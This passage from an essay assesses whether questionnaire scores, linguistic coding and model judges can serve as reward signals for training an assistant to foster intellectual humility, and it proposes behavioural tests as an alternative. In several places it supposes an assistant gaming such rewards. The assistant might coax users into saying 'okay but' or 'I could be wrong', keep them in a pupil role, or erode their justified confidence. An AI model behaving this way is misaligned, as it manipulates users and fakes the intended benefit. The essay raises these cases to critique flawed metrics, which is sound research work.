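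Hanel and colleagues suggest that people who consider themselves open-minded may see little need to show it, and may not have had a formal debate in mind when they filled in the questionnaire. One debate is also a small sample of anyone's behaviour. In support of the scale used in the trial, they cite an earlier study in which its high scorers were better at telling weak arguments from strong ones.

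The experiment also shows how to measure humility without first teaching participants how to score well. Before the debate, some participants wrote about the value that mattered most to them, and others wrote about which drinks they liked. Neither group was taught about humility, and the linguists didn't know who had written what. Those who wrote about their values scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on humility in the debate. However, they were no better at telling strong arguments from weak ones, so they may only have sounded humbler. An assistant rewarded on this formula could score well by getting users to say "okay but" more often, even if they became no humbler.

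What people choose to read is another behavioural measure, similar to RUE. Gollwitzer (2024), in *Intellectual humility as a tool to combat false beliefs*, studied people with false beliefs about vaccine risks or the 2020 US election. Those with more intellectual humility explored more information that contradicted their false beliefs, and those who explored more of it revised their beliefs more. But intellectual humility did not directly predict revision.

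A model judge could also check users' messages for humility. *Chrysalis* (2025) used GPT-4o for this because it had agreed with human judgement more than 80 per cent of the time in earlier work. On average, GPT-4o found humility in 24 per cent of a participant's messages when an AI tutored them and in 10 per cent when they taught the AI. Pupils have more occasion to say that they don't understand something, so the difference probably doesn't mean that people became less humble when they changed roles. A reward based on these ratings would encourage an assistant to keep its users in the role of pupil.

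Simulated users couldn't answer the questionnaires in place of real people. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026) reports that language models averaged 41 on a humility scale, compared with 29 for human experts, but the models' higher scores did not come with more coherent disability assessments. Experts who rated themselves as humbler did not make more consistent decisions either.

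### Doubt where confidence was warranted

Agreeing more strongly with any of the six statements raises the score, whether or not the person has good reason to doubt her beliefs. Suppose a user holds 100 beliefs, each with a credence of 0.95, and 95 of them are true. Her average Brier score is about 0.048. If the dialogue leads her to lower every credence to 0.8, her average score worsens to 0.07, but she can now agree more strongly that her beliefs may be wrong. The bypass supporter who had a good answer to the objection about new drivers could likewise be talked out of justified confidence.

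Prike, Holloway and Ecker (2024), in *Intellectual humility is associated with greater misinformation discernment and metacognitive insight*, found that humbler people were better at telling true headlines from false ones. They found no link between humility and a tendency to call headlines false regardless of whether they were true. This offers some reassurance that humbler people aren't simply more cautious, but the study measured the humility people already had. A chatbot that raises humility scores in twelve minutes might do so by making people doubt true and false claims equally, and the trial didn't test for this.

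More doubt could also be unpleasant. PsyPost's *Two forms of intellectual humility have opposite links to mental health* quotes a researcher, Prinzing, who noticed that the reasons to expect humility to harm well-being all concerned its self-focused side. If people rely on fairly fixed beliefs to make sense of their lives, unsettling those beliefs may make them feel worse.

### One score for hundreds of replies

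Training an assistant requires knowing which replies to encourage, but a questionnaire two weeks later gives a single score for everything the assistant said during that time. The score also reflects whatever else happened to the user, including arguments with friends and things they read.

The trial's own figures give an idea of the difficulty. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference d between two equal groups, at the usual threshold for significance, you need about

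2 × (2.8 × σ / d)²

people in each group, where σ is the standard deviation of individual changes. With σ at 0.4 and d at 0.187, that is about 72 people per group for the whole dialogue. Suppose ten of the chatbot's replies had contributed equally to the effect. To detect the contribution of one of them, d would be a tenth as large and each group would need a hundred times as many people, or about 7,200.

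A developer could give every reply in a conversation the same reward. Over a very large number of conversations, helpful replies would tend to receive more reward than useless ones, but with fewer conversations, training would also reinforce useless remarks that happened to come before a high score. Alternatively, a reward model could predict the later questionnaire score at every turn, as Hackenburg and colleagues' model did for belief change. But users who write "I could be wrong" are probably more likely to choose the humble answers later, so the assistant might learn to elicit that phrase.

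It would be more informative to leave out one ingredient at random, such as the final stage or the Socratic questions, and see whether the effect shrinks. Mahjabin and Baten recommend this because they can't tell from their trial which ingredients mattered. The results could help a developer design a better dialogue, but wouldn't provide a score for each reply.

Some users also won't return for the survey. In the trial, 54 of the 400 participants didn't complete all three, with similar rates in both groups. If users who found an assistant irritating were more likely to ignore the survey, the assistant would score better than it should.

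### The behaviour that would settle it

The deciding outcome would be how people revise beliefs that the dialogue never mentioned. Some weeks after the dialogue, in a seemingly unrelated study, researchers could ask both groups for their credences in several claims, some true and some false. Participants would choose what to read about each claim, then see a mix of strong and weak arguments against their own view, and give their credences again. If the dialogue had made people humbler in a useful sense, they should revise their credences more than the control group in response to strong arguments, but no more in response to weak ones. Their Brier scores should also improve more. If only their questionnaire answers differed from the control group's, a demand effect would be the more likely explanation.

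Forecasts would also work, since nobody knows the answers in advance. *Predicting progress* describes a three-year tournament with 520 people that tested whether humility predicts accuracy in forecasting trends such as armed conflict and carbon dioxide concentrations. A developer could run a similar tournament and randomly assign half the entrants to have the dialogue.

Mahjabin and Baten are wary of behavioural tests because someone may seek information because she is curious or anxious, and may disagree politely because she dislikes conflict. A single task could therefore measure how people behave in one setting instead of general humility, so they suggest developing a set of tasks. This is a good reason not to rank individuals by one task, but the problem matters less in a randomised trial, where both groups should start out equally curious and anxious on average. If the dialogue made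 people respond better to evidence by making them more curious, that would still be intellectual growth, even if it wasn't humility.

Measuring the effect on behaviour would require several topics and probably many more than 400 people, because that effect could be smaller than the effect on questionnaire scores.
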